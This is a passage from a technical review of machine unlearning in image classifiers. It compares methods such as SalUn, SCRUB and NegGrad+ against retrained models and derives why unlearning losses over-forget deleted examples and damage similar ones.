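On CIFAR-10, SalUn's nearest-centre score is almost the same as the original model's and twice the retrained model's. The deleted class still forms a cluster, as it does in the plot by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues. Random labelling also leaves far more structure than retraining does, and the same is true of both methods when ten CIFAR-100 classes are deleted.

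The results for a single CIFAR-100 class are harder to interpret. A probe recognises the deleted class better in the retrained model, which never trained on it, than in the original model. This may be because the retrained backbone already fits the retained training images closely, so most of the probe's remaining loss comes from the deleted class and the probe predicts it too often. The drop in accuracy on retained classes, from 76.01% with the model's own head to 74.09% with the probe, fits this explanation. The figures are also noisy because each class has only 100 test images. SalUn scores below the retrained model on the probe and above it on the nearest-centre test, so the conclusion of a study that used only one of these measures would depend on which one it used.

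NegGrad+ scores below the retrained model on both measures for that class, by 18 points on the probe and 29 on the nearest-centre test. Its embeddings of the class are more disordered than retraining would make them. Gao and colleagues treat lower scores as better and see room to outperform the retrained model. If retraining is the standard, however, a score below the retrained model's indicates excessive forgetting, though some researchers seek this on purpose.

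Yong and colleagues provide the most careful comparison with retraining. They deleted the airplane class from CIFAR-10, retrained ResNet-18 ten times without it, and compared seven unlearned models with those ten. The table shows four of the seven. Amnesiac, as usually implemented, is a form of random labelling. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. POUR-P leaves the earlier layers unchanged and projects the final embeddings into a smaller space. The CKA column gives each model's average similarity to the retrained models, computed on the deleted airplanes. The last column is the distance the airplanes' mean embedding moved from its position in the original model, divided by the distance it moved under retraining.

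| Model | Output accuracy on airplanes (%) | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) | CKA with retrained models | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 0.580 | 0 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 45.14 | 0.800 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 0.517 | 1.07 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 74.68 | 0.087 | 1.61 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 | 0.603 | 1.31 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 0.627 | 1.09 |

Amnesiac and SSD moved the airplanes farther than retraining did, but a probe can still pick the airplanes out much more easily than it should. In the t-SNE plots, the airplanes also remained clustered in both models. Excess displacement and leftover structure can therefore occur together.

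SCRUB closely matches the retrained model on the probe and on the size of the shift, and its plot looked the most like the retrained model's. Gao and colleagues' results also put SCRUB near the retrained model on the CIFAR-10 probe. But CKA shows a difference that the plots and probes don't. SCRUB's score is lower than the original model's, so the way the airplanes are arranged relative to one another is less like the retrained model's than it was before unlearning.

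Computing the relative shift requires subtracting one model's embeddings from another's, which usually makes no sense. It is more defensible here because Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 models from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably kept the models' coordinates roughly aligned. They don't report how much the shift varies between retrained models, so 1.07 may be ordinary variation, but 1.31 and 1.61 are stronger evidence of excess shift.

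The retrained models' probe scores in the two studies, 45.14% and 77.35%, also show that a probe score means little by itself. Both come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one class deleted, but the studies trained their models and probes differently, and Yong and colleagues scored the probe on the deleted training images instead of test images. A probe accuracy of 60% would look like leftover structure compared with the first score and excessive removal compared with the second.

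### Excess displacement when other examples of the class remain

None of these measurements applies to the setting of the SalUn plot, where most of each class stays in training. The closest is Cosma and Finke's rank score, which needs no retrained model. For each deleted example, they compute the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of its nearest retained neighbour. They compute the same nearest-neighbour similarity for every retained example, and the score is the share of retained examples whose similarity is no higher than the deleted example's. A deleted example that is about as close to the retained data as a typical retained example should score about 0.50. A higher score means that it is unusually close to the retained data, which Cosma and Finke interpret as leftover memory, and a lower score means that it has been pushed away.

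They tested this on 10,000 images from each of three datasets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and deleted 5%. Before unlearning, the scores were about 0.50. In ResNet-18, NegGrad+ reduced them to between 0.03 and 0.16, and SCRUB to between 0.11 and 0.37. At 0.03, the average deleted image is more isolated than about 97% of the retained ones. In a small three-layer network, most methods left the scores near 0.50, so the displacement may depend on the network's capacity.

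These are the clearest numbers for excess displacement of deleted images, but they have limits. The target of 0.50 comes from an argument about how images that blend in should score. A retrained model might score somewhat lower because it trained only on the retained images, but that could hardly account for a score of 0.03. The score also ignores labels. A deleted truck image in the middle of the frog cluster would have close neighbours and could score 0.50, so the test can miss the kind of error that matters most. Cosma and Finke leave open whether better-tuned versions of NegGrad+ and SCRUB would displace the images less.

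The direction of the error also depended on the unlearning method in a test that deleted people from a network trained to classify the gender of faces. When the forget set contained every photograph of the chosen people and made up 1% of the data, the score was 0.94 before unlearning. SCRUB lowered it to 0.24. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three deletion sizes tested.

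Cosma and Finke's main experiments used a small network and ten tabular datasets, including census and medical data. Here they did compare with retraining, after random deletions of 1%, 5% and 10%. They gave the original and retrained models the same random start to keep the coordinates comparable, then measured the cosine similarity between each record's embeddings in the unlearned and retrained models. Their score is the mean similarity for the deleted records minus the median similarity for the retained ones. It was negative for all four methods at all three deletion sizes, significantly in 10 of the 12 cases. They interpret the negative scores as leftover memory.

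The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The gaps are tiny, between about −0.001 and −0.005, and their sign shows only that the deleted records match the retrained model less well than the retained records do. This would also happen if unlearning moved the deleted records too far. All four methods left the deleted records farther from their positions in the retrained model than they had been before unlearning, so unlearning itself caused at least part of the mismatch.

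Using a mean for one group and a median for the other also affects the score. When a few records match very badly, the mean falls below the median, so the score can be negative even if both groups follow the same distribution. Cosma and Finke report, somewhat reassuringly, that pairs of retrained models can reach a gap of zero. But when they used means for both groups, the number of significant cases on a simpler statistical test fell from 12 to 3, and the sign reversed in 5 of the original 12.

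### Variation among retrained models

Retrained models vary with the random initialization and the order of the training data, so the fair test of an unlearned model is whether it falls within the range of that variation.

Yong and colleagues found that pairs of retrained models had CKA scores between 0.777 and 0.836 on the deleted airplanes. A score of 1 is therefore too strict a standard for unlearned models, but the range is narrow enough to be useful. All seven unlearned models scored below that range.

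Because they had only ten retrained models, they resampled the group 10,000 times and recomputed the range each time, for each of six measures. A model failed a measure if it fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, passed if it did so in at most 5%, and was otherwise inconclusive. Every unlearned model except POUR-P failed all six measures; POUR-P was inconclusive on two. As a check, they tested a retrained model that had not been used to set the range. It passed five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, falling outside the range in 18% of the resamples. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model can match retraining on these six measures and still differ in some other way.

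One of the six measures compares the direction in which unlearning moved the retained images' mean embedding with the direction in which retraining moved it. This measure is less informative than it looks, because there may be no single correct direction. For two retrained models, the cosine between the directions was only 0.44 to 0.65. Retraining without airplanes should hardly change how the model treats the other nine classes, so most of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs. If the original model and the two retrained ones were three random runs, the cosine would be about 0.5, because the two shifts would share only their starting point.

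SCRUB moved the mean embedding of the retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining did, although its accuracy on those images was 98.98%. Large changes to the embeddings of retained examples can therefore leave the model's predictions intact.

For a single deleted image, the variation may be much greater than these averages suggest. Suppose that an unusual truck at the edge of its cluster lands among the trucks in six of ten retrained models and among the automobiles in the other four. An unlearned model that puts it with the automobiles hasn't clearly over-forgotten it, even if the one retrained model in the experiment puts it with the trucks. Because the SalUn plot shows only one retrained model, it can support a claim that many images moved outwards, but not a claim about any one of them.

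Matching the range may sometimes be impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Jiatong Yu, Yinghui He and colleagues study language models trained in several stages, each with its own data. They show that the outcome of an unlearning method that uses only gradients from the forget set depends on the order of those stages, so such a method can't match retraining in every case. The result doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set, such as SalUn, or rule out a close match for an image classifier trained in one stage.

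### The cost of the reference

Comparing against a retrained model requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, as Cosma and Finke point out. An operator able to retrain after each request could deploy the retrained model and would not need the unlearned one. Ten retrained models are enough to estimate the variation among them, but training them takes ten times as much computation.

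Researchers usually answer that they need the retrained models only to test a method, not each time someone uses it. Yong and colleagues trained ten such models in just under an hour on one data-centre graphics processor and used them to judge all seven methods. However, these models are a valid reference for only one forget set, one network and one training recipe. Deleting a different random 10% of the images would require a new set of retrained models, and Yong and colleagues leave deletions of individual examples to future work. This is one reason why the best-calibrated measurements concern class forgetting, while the evidence on over-forgetting within surviving clusters consists of a plot and a score without a retrained model for comparison.

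Testing in advance also relies on the method behaving the same way on the operator's own model. SCRUB reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 67.77% with the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, even with settings chosen for that case. Since its effect on accuracy didn't carry over between benchmarks, there is little reason to trust that its effect on embeddings will.

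Retraining takes less compute when the deleted data was added late in training. Yong and colleagues suggest that an operator who adapted a released model to its own images can repeat only the adaptation, without the deleted images. This doesn't help with examples from the released model's original training data.

For random forgetting, an operator can check for over-forgetting without retraining a model. Deleted images should look like unseen ones to the unlearned model, so the operator can compare its distance ratios for deleted trucks and new trucks. If the deleted trucks lie much farther out, the method has probably pushed them too far. The check fails if unlearning has also displaced the new trucks, because both groups would then have moved together.

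## Theory: why unlearning losses push deleted examples too far

Common unlearning losses do not stop changing the model's prediction on a deleted example once it matches the retrained model's. They keep moving the prediction away from the true label, and how far it moves depends on the strength and length of the run. A loss that stopped once the predictions matched could safely run for any length of time.

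### The push on the true class

A classifier head gives each class a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is the logit of class *j*, its probability is

*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is −log *p*<sub>*y*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability the model assigns to *y*, the label used in training. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit, is *p*<sub>*y*</sub> − 1 for the label's logit and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> for every other logit *j*. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the label's logit and lowers the rest.

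Let *p* now be the probability that the model being edited gives to a deleted example's true class. The downward push on that class's logit depends on the unlearning loss:

- With a fixed wrong label, the true class is one of the "other" classes, so the push is *p*, as Yu and colleagues derive. It fades as confidence falls, but it ends only when *p* reaches zero.
- Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training gradient, so the push is 1 − *p*. It grows as confidence falls, and the loss it maximises, −log *p*, has no upper limit.
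- With fresh random labels, drawn at each step from all *C* classes, the average target is uniform: every class gets 1/*C*. The average push is *p* − 1/*C*, which ends when the model gives the true class no more than a random guess would. If the method draws only from the wrong classes, the average push is *p* again.

Suppose that a deleted truck starts at *p* = 0.95 and that retraining would give it 0.70. For a classifier with ten classes, the pushes are:

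| Loss | Push | At 0.95 | At 0.70 | At 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrong label | *p* | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 − *p* | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Fresh random labels | *p* − 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

All three losses should stop lowering the truck's probability at 0.70, but they continue past it. Training on fresh random labels does eventually stop lowering it, but only at 0.10, which is far too low. With a hundred classes, it would stop at 0.01.

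The losses also overshoot at different speeds. Suppose that only "truck" and "frog" matter, and that each step changes both logits by 0.1 times their gradients. With the wrong label "frog", the probability of "truck" falls from 0.95 to 0.70 in about 12 steps and takes another 57 to reach 0.10. Gradient ascent needs about 95 steps to reach 0.70, but only 27 more to reach 0.10. Real step counts would differ, because training changes the logits indirectly, through the network's weights. Still, the difference helps explain why results for gradient ascent vary so much. Gradient ascent has almost no effect on a confidently classified example at first, then moves it quickly, so a mild run under-forgets and a slightly longer one can go far past the target.

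An unlearning loss would stop at the right point if it trained the model towards a target of *r*, the retrained model's probability for the true class. The push would be *p* − *r*, where *p* is the current model's probability for that class, so it would be zero at *r* and reverse if *p* fell below *r*. But an operator who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know *r*. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024).

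### Why training on retained examples does not set the right target

Many methods also train on the retain set with its true labels, which counteracts the unlearning loss. The two losses can balance, but usually not where the model's predictions match those of the retrained model.

Suppose the training data contains five almost identical truck photographs, the network gives each the same probability *p* of being a truck, and someone asks for one to be deleted. If the unlearning method relabels the deleted photograph "frog" and weights all five equally, each retained photograph pushes the truck logit up by 1 − *p*, and the deleted one pushes it down by *p*. These balance when 4(1 − *p*) = *p*, at *p* = 0.80. A retrained model would be trained on four photographs labelled "truck" and none labelled "frog", so its *p* would be close to 1. The unlearned model has over-forgotten the deleted photograph,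 and its truck probability for the four retained ones has fallen too.

An unusual truck with no close counterpart is less protected, because the backbone can learn the wrong label for it without much changing its predictions for other trucks. Its *p* can therefore fall almost to zero.

With gradient ascent, by contrast, the four retained photographs push the prediction up by 4(1 − *p*) in total and the deleted one pushes it down by only 1 − *p*, so the net push is upward for any *p* below 1. The prediction stays close to 1, which is correct in this case. For the unusual truck, little opposes the downward push, which strengthens as the prediction gets worse. This difference could explain why NegGrad+ made too many errors on the deleted TinyImageNet images but was too confident overall.

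### Does training on an example always raise confidence in it?

Unlearning losses are based on the assumption that the model's confidence in a deleted example should fall. Yu and colleagues' Proposition 2 supports this for a single example by showing that a model trained on the example gives the example's true class at least as much probability as a model trained on the same data without it.

The proof compares two minimisers. Let *A*(*θ*) be the total loss on all the other training examples for a model with weights *θ*, and let *ℓ*(*θ*) be the loss on the example itself. The original model's weights, *θ*<sub>o</sub>, minimise *A* + *ℓ*, and the retrained model's weights, *θ*<sub>r</sub>, minimise *A* alone. Therefore:

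*A*(*θ*<sub>o</sub>) + *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>o</sub>) ≤ *A*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>) + *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>)

*A*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>) ≤ *A*(*θ*<sub>o</sub>)

Adding the two lines and cancelling *A* gives *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>o</sub>) ≤ *ℓ*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>). A lower cross-entropy loss means a higher probability for the true class, so the original model assigns that class at least as high a probability as the retrained model does.

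The proof holds for exact minimisers, but training a deep network only approximates one, and retraining results vary from run to run. A particular retrained model can therefore be more confident about a deleted example than the original model was.

The proposition seems to hold well on average, though. Georgiev and colleagues trained thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fitted datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's output on an image from the list of examples it trained on. When the image was itself a training example, it usually had the largest weight in its own formula, so removing it from the training data reduced the model's performance on that image more than removing any other example did.

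For a larger forget set, the same proof shows only that the total loss on the deleted examples can't fall after retraining. The model can still become more confident on individual examples. Suppose someone deletes photographs of two similar vans, one labelled "truck" and the other "automobile". The original model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90, for a total loss of 0.62. A model retrained without either photograph might give both vans a probability of 0.75 for "truck" and 0.25 for "automobile". The total loss rises to 1.67, but confidence in the first van's label also rises, from 0.60 to 0.75. Any unlearning loss that lowers the original model's confidence in that label moves it away from the retrained model's value from the first step.

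Proposition 2 also doesn't imply that confidence should fall noticeably. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the loss on deleted examples may hardly rise if the model can generalise from similar retained ones. After random forgetting, the model can do this for most deleted trucks.

### Do methods without retained data over-forget?

Yu and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that a method with access only to the forget set will frequently over-forget deleted examples, and is prone to do so severely. The proof uses random labelling, whose gradient keeps pushing the predicted probability of the true class towards zero. A retrained model would still recognise the example from what it had learned about the class, but without retained data, nothing in the loss stops the probability from being pushed too low. Yu and colleagues extend the conclusion to other gradient-based methods because, they argue,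 these methods differ mainly in how they compute the unlearning gradient.

This argument describes what happens if the method runs for long enough. It doesn't bound how many examples a method over-forgets in a run of ordinary length, or put a number on "frequently". Extending it to gradient ascent weakens it, because gradient ascent's push on confidently classified examples starts small, whereas the push from a wrong label starts large.

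Yu and colleagues' own experiments don't show the pattern the proposition predicts. They tested gradient ascent, which in its plain form uses no retained data, in ten combinations of dataset, network and forget set. In nine of them, accuracy on the deleted images stayed above the retrained model's, often by a wide margin. When half of CIFAR-100 was deleted, accuracy on the deleted images was 96.56% after gradient ascent and 48.44% after retraining. Some of the nine results may not be independent, since the gradient ascent figures are identical in two pairs of experiments with different forget sets.

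CIFAR-10 was the exception. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the deleted images was 58.67%, compared with 65.94% after retraining. Accuracy on the retained images also fell, to 84.28%, so the updates were probably stronger than in most of the other experiments.

Random labelling fell below the retrained model's accuracy in eight of the ten experiments, even though it probably used retained data, since its retain accuracy never dropped below 95%. Accuracy can miss a loss of confidence, so gradient ascent may still have over-forgotten some images. But the results suggest that the choice of loss and the strength of the updates matter more than access to the retain set.

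Yu and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate, which may have affected the comparison. Gradient ascent quickly ruins a model if the rate is too high, so tuning to keep the model usable would tend to favor mild settings, which lead to under-forgetting.

### A loss that pushes examples away from their neighbours

Random labelling and gradient ascent act on the model's outputs, and any movement of the embeddings is a side effect. *Contrastive Unlearning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moves the embeddings directly. It reverses supervised contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

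At each step, the method takes a deleted example with embedding *z* and a random batch of retained examples. Let *P* be the embeddings in the batch that belong to the same class as the deleted example, and let *N* be those from other classes. The loss for the deleted example is

*L* = −(1/|*N*|) Σ<sub>*a*∈*N*</sub> log [ exp(*z*·*a*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*b*∈*P*</sub> exp(*z*·*b*/*T*) ]

Here |*N*| is the number of embeddings in *N*, the dot product *z*·*a* measures the similarity of two embeddings, and *T* is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Separating the logarithm makes the two effects easier to see:

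*L* = log Σ<sub>*b*∈*P*</sub> exp(*z*·*b*/*T*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ<sub>*a*∈*N*</sub> *z*·*a*/*T*

Reducing the first term pushes a deleted truck away from the retained trucks, and reducing the rest of the expression pulls it towards automobiles, frogs and everything else in the batch. This also moves the retained trucks away from the deleted one and the other retained examples towards it. Lee and colleagues add an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retained batch to move the retained examples back.

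This loss doesn't stop pushing at the retrained model's embedding either. Its gradient with respect to *z* is a weighted average of the embeddings in *P* minus the average of those in *N*, all divided by *T*. While the classes form separate clusters, the two averages differ and the push continues. If the method fixes the length of the embeddings, the loss is lowest when *z* points in the direction from the same-class average to the other-class average. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes a deleted truck away from the other trucks even if retraining would leave it among them.

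In class forgetting, *P* is empty, so Lee and colleagues replace the sum over *P* with the number of examples in *N*. They intend this to weaken the pull towards other classes, but dividing by a constant inside a logarithm only adds a constant to the loss and leaves its gradient unchanged. The loss still pulls deleted examples towards all the other classes at once, while a retrained model places most deleted trucks with the automobiles.

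Khalil and colleagues object that the method pushes deleted examples out of their original clusters, which harms the model by causing many misclassifications. A retrained model classifies most randomly deleted examples correctly, so forcing them out can't be the right aim. The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper is open to this objection because it describes the deleted embeddings as ending up in the middle of all the remaining ones, far from every class.

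The published version, *Contrastive Unlearning* (2025), argues that a model places its training examples deep inside their class's region, while unseen examples usually land in the correct region but closer to its edge. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference. The method therefore has the more careful aim of moving a deleted example outwards only until it resembles an unseen one. The loss itself doesn't stop there, so for random forgetting, a separate rule ends the run when accuracy on a sample of deleted examples drops below accuracy on a sample of test examples. Going much further, the paper argues, would mean deliberately making the model misclassify the deleted examples.

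After ResNet-18 unlearned 500 random images, its accuracy on them was 81.69%, compared with 85.30% for the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 81.86%, compared with 84.68%. This loss is moderate, and the deleted images were not pushed out of their clusters wholesale. The loss was larger with a vision transformer, whose accuracy was 59.67% on the deleted images, compared with 73.40% for retraining, and 62.02% on the test images, compared with 73.28%. The stopping rule compares the unlearned model only with itself, so it accepted a model that had become much worse on both the deleted and the test images.

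*Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to the embeddings of text, where a similar stopping problem would arise.

### Why one stopping time cannot suit every example

A stopping rule that is right on average would still leave errors on individual examples. Suppose three deleted trucks all start at 0.95, and retraining would give them 0.93, 0.70 and 0.20. With a fixed wrong label and the two-class steps used earlier, they reach those values after about 2, 12 and 40 steps. Stopping after 12 steps leaves all three at about 0.70, which is right for one truck but over-forgets the ordinary truck that should be at 0.93 and under-forgets the unusual one that should be at 0.20.

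Georgiev and colleagues observed this overshoot in SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to diverge from it on the forget set. They retrained many CIFAR-10 models without the forget set and recorded the range of outputs these models gave for each deleted image. They then tracked how well SCRUB's outputs fitted that range as unlearning continued. Different images reached their best fit at different times, and many then moved past it, so no single stopping time would have been best for all of them.

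Georgiev and colleagues tested whether the missing targets caused the overshooting by training the model to reduce the squared difference between its logits and a retrained model's, on the deleted images and a sample of the retained ones. Images still reached their targets at different speeds, but they rarely overshot, because the loss stops pushing on an image once its logits match. Stopping late therefore does little harm. The experiment differs from SCRUB in more than the targets, but it is strong evidence that gradient-based unlearning can work without overshooting if each example has its own target.

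Where a deleted example should end up also depends on what else is in the forget set. For random forget sets, Georgiev and colleagues could predict the retrained model's outputs just as well when they counted only each deleted example's effect on itself, not its effects on the others. For non-random forget sets, this simplification made the predictions worse, especially for the images that were already hardest to predict. If someone deletes twenty photographs of the same unusual truck, each one should lose more confidence than if it were the only one deleted, because the other nineteen can no longer support it. Fixing the amount of forgetting for each example in advance would not account for this.

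In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to predict which examples will be pushed too far. They divide the forget set into boundary examples, which the original model classifies with low confidence, and ordinary examples, which it classifies with high confidence. Under gradient ascent, a boundary image at *p* = 0.60 gets a push of 0.40 and an ordinary image at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, so the boundary images dominate the average update.

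Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the boundary images under-forgotten, because the average direction suits none of them exactly and the learning rate has to stay small to protect the retain set. The ordinary images contribute little to the update, but it also changes weights they depend on. According to Li and colleagues, this change moves the weights out of the region where the loss on the ordinary images is low, so the model over-forgets them. They conclude that no single learning rate suits both groups.

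The conclusion agrees with Georgiev and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues present the argument as two theorems, but it is informal. They don't calculate how far either group moves relative to a retrained model. They also assume that the shared update is large enough to move the ordinary images out of their low-loss region. That region is flat, so moderate changes to the weights should have little effect on these images.

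The split between the two groups also depends on the loss. When the loss uses wrong labels, the push is *p*, so the ordinary image at 0.99 gets a larger push than the boundary image at 0.60, although retraining would usually change its prediction less. Ordinary images can then be over-forgotten without any interference from the boundary images. This fits Yoo and colleagues' finding that SalUn, which uses random labels, misclassified some of the easy images that the retrained model still classified correctly.

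## Theory: why the damage reaches similar examples

An unlearning method changes a model's weights, which are shared across all examples, so it can't change the prediction on one example in isolation. Two truck photographs with nearby embeddings tend to activate many of the same neurons, an overlap that Kumaran and colleagues call feature entanglement. If one photograph is deleted and the other is retained, a weight that matters for the first will probably matter for the second too. SalUn chooses weights by their importance to the forget set, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same weight can be important to both photographs.

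A linear model shows how the change spreads. Suppose the backbone is frozen and the head has a single output, so the prediction for an embedding *x* is the inner product ⟨*θ*, *x*⟩, where *θ* is the head's weight vector. The gradient of the loss on a deleted example *x*<sub>f</sub> is a multiple of *x*<sub>f</sub>, so a step on that example changes the weights to *θ* + *s x*<sub>f</sub> for some number *s*. The prediction on any other example *x*<sub>q</sub> then changes by *s*⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩.

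If both embeddings have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. An example with a cosine of 0.9 moves 90% as far as the deleted one, and an example at a right angle to it doesn't move. The unlearning loss determines only the size and sign of *s*. Dolgova and Stich use this geometry to compare three unlearning procedures with retraining.

### Gradient ascent

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns linear regression, in which the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The data follow a linear rule plus random noise with variance *σ*², there are more examples than dimensions, and the forget set is a single example.

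Let *e*<sub>f</sub> and *e*<sub>q</sub> be the original model's errors on the deleted example and on a retained one. Each step of gradient ascent with learning rate *η* multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2*η*‖*x*<sub>f</sub>‖². The same step changes the error on the retained example by 2*η*⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩ times the current error on the deleted one. Adding up *T* steps gives

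error on *x*<sub>q</sub> = *e*<sub>q</sub> + (⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩ / ‖*x*<sub>f</sub>‖²) [(1 + 2*η*‖*x*<sub>f</sub>‖²)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1] *e*<sub>f</sub>

Dolgova and Stich then square this error and average over the noise. With many training examples, *e*<sub>q</sub> and *e*<sub>f</sub> are almost uncorrelated, and retraining without one example hardly changes the loss on the others. The retained example's excess loss over retraining is therefore approximately

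⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩² · *c* · *σ*²

where *c* depends on the deleted example, the learning rate and the number of steps, but not on the retained example.

For embeddings of length 1, retained examples with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 have squared inner products of 0.81 and 0.09, so the nearer one has nine times as much excess loss. That ratio stays the same throughout the run, but both losses grow quickly. With a learning rate of 0.05, the nearer example's excess loss is about 2.1*σ*² after 10 steps and 26.6*σ*² after 20.

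The growth is exponential because the gradient of the squared error increases with the error. It wouldn't be exponential in a classifier trained with cross-entropy, because the gradient with respect to the true class's logit can't exceed 1 in magnitude. But the dependence on the inner product still holds for a linear classifier.

### Random labels

Proposition 3.2 covers two-class logistic regression. The model gives each example one logit *z*, and the probability of the first class, here "truck", is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). At each step, the method randomly assigns every deleted example one of the two labels with equal probability.

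Here Dolgova and Stich assume that there are at least as many feature dimensions as training examples, and that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. The model can then reproduce any set of logits on its training data exactly, which is called interpolation. They also assume that the original and retrained models give the same logits to the retained examples, so any change in a retained example's logits during unlearning is an error relative to retraining.

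Whichever labels the coin produces, each step moves the weights along the embeddings of the deleted examples. With one deleted example and no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training), the result is

logit error on *x*<sub>q</sub> = (⟨*x*<sub>q</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩ / ⟨*x*<sub>f</sub>, *x*<sub>f</sub>⟩) × (change in the logit of *x*<sub>f</sub>)

Suppose training on random labels lowers a deleted truck's logit from 4 to 0, and its probability from 0.98 to 0.50. Retained neighbours whose cosines with the deleted truck are 0.9 and 0.3 have their logits lowered by 3.6 and 1.2. If they are also trucks that started with logits of 4, their logits end at 0.4 and 2.8, and their probabilities at 0.60 and 0.94. The model still classifies both correctly, so accuracy wouldn't reveal the damage.

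A logit error doesn't always make a prediction worse. For example, the same update moves a retained automobile with a cosine of 0.9 from a logit of −1 to −4.6, which raises the predicted probability of "automobile", the correct class. With only two classes, the loss of accuracy therefore falls on neighbours from the deleted example's own class. With more classes, the loss also depends on which classes gain the probability that "truck" loses.

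When the forget set contains several examples, the cosine is replaced by the projection of *x*<sub>q</sub> onto the span of the deleted embeddings, which has one coefficient for each of them. Without weight decay, the logit error is the sum of the deleted examples' logit changes, each multiplied by its coefficient. Suppose two deleted trucks have orthogonal embeddings, and a retained truck has a cosine of 0.6 with both. If both deleted logits fall from 4 to 0, the retained truck's logit falls by 4.8, more than that of the close neighbour of a single deleted truck in the earlier example. The distance to the nearest deleted example can therefore understate the risk.

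Weight decay adds a second error by shrinking every logit towards zero. If random labelling with weight decay runs to convergence on the forget set alone, all the weights reach zero and the model gives every input a probability of 0.50. The damage then reaches even examples unlike the deleted ones. In shorter runs, which are usual in practice, the damage is concentrated near the forget set.

Dolgova and Stich simulated both procedures on artificial data, and in both the error grew with alignment to the deleted example. They used the simulations to check the algebra, and experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100 to test whether real networks show the same pattern.

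### Fine-tuning on the retain set

Proposition 3.3 covers the case where training also includes the whole retain set with its true targets. A coin-toss label averages to a target of 0.50, which is a logit of zero. Because the model can reproduce any set of logits on the training data, it can both fit the retained examples' targets and give the deleted examples a logit of zero. As weight decay becomes negligible, the converged model agrees with the retrained one on every retained example.

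The unlearned model may not agree with the retrained model on new images. Suppose a new truck's embedding is the average of the embeddings of a retained truck and a deleted one. The retrained model gives the retained truck a logit of 4 and the deleted truck a logit of 3, so it gives the new truck 3.5, a probability of 0.97. The unlearned model also gives the retained truck 4 but gives the deleted truck 0, so it gives the new truck 2, a probability of 0.88.

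In general, the error on a new image depends on its component along the deleted examples. This result requires the retrained model to have the smallest weights of all the solutions that fit the retained data. An operator who checks only the retained training images could therefore find no damage even though the model has become less confident on similar new images.

### Target mismatch

Dolgova and Stich call the cause of these errors target mismatch. The method trains the deleted examples towards predictions that the retrained model wouldn't make, and the error spreads to other examples through shared features. Target mismatch happens when a method uses wrong targets in place of the missing ones that Georgiev and colleagues describe.

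The example with the new truck works for any target. If unlearning gives the deleted truck a logit of *t*, and retraining would give it *r*, the error on the new truck is 0.5(*t* − *r*), because half of its embedding comes from the deleted truck. With *r* = 3:

| Logit given to the deleted truck | Effect on the deleted truck | Logit of the new truck | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over-forgetting | 2.0 | −1.5 |
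| 3 | Faithful forgetting | 3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | Under-forgetting | 4.5 | +1.0 |

Under-forgetting therefore causes errors on similar examples too. A higher "truck" logit does not reduce accuracy on new trucks, but it could make the model misclassify an automobile that resembles the deleted truck.

In a multi-class classifier, an unlearning target can also be wrong even if it gives the true class the right probability. Suppose that retraining would give a deleted truck image 0.70 for "truck" and 0.30 for "automobile", while the unlearning target is 0.70 for "truck" and 0.30 for "frog". The model would pass a test of faithful forgetting that compares only the true class's probability, but similar images will still shift towards "frog".

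Over-forgetting is one of several possible causes of collateral damage, and it doesn't always cause any. If an unusual truck's embedding is at right angles to every other example's, a linear model can over-forget that truck without changing its predictions for the others. Dolgova and Stich propose Local Teacher Distillation, which is meant to reduce every kind of mismatch by estimating the missing predictions from nearby retained examples.

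### Rare features and common ones

The plain cosine isn't always the right measure of which examples are at risk. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyse methods that minimise the retain loss minus *ρ* times the forget loss, much as NegGrad+ does. For linear regression with one deleted example, they derive the exact difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on any input *x*<sub>a</sub>:

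difference = (*ρ*/*n*) *k*<sub>af</sub> *e* / (1 − (*ρ*/*n*) *k*<sub>ff</sub>)

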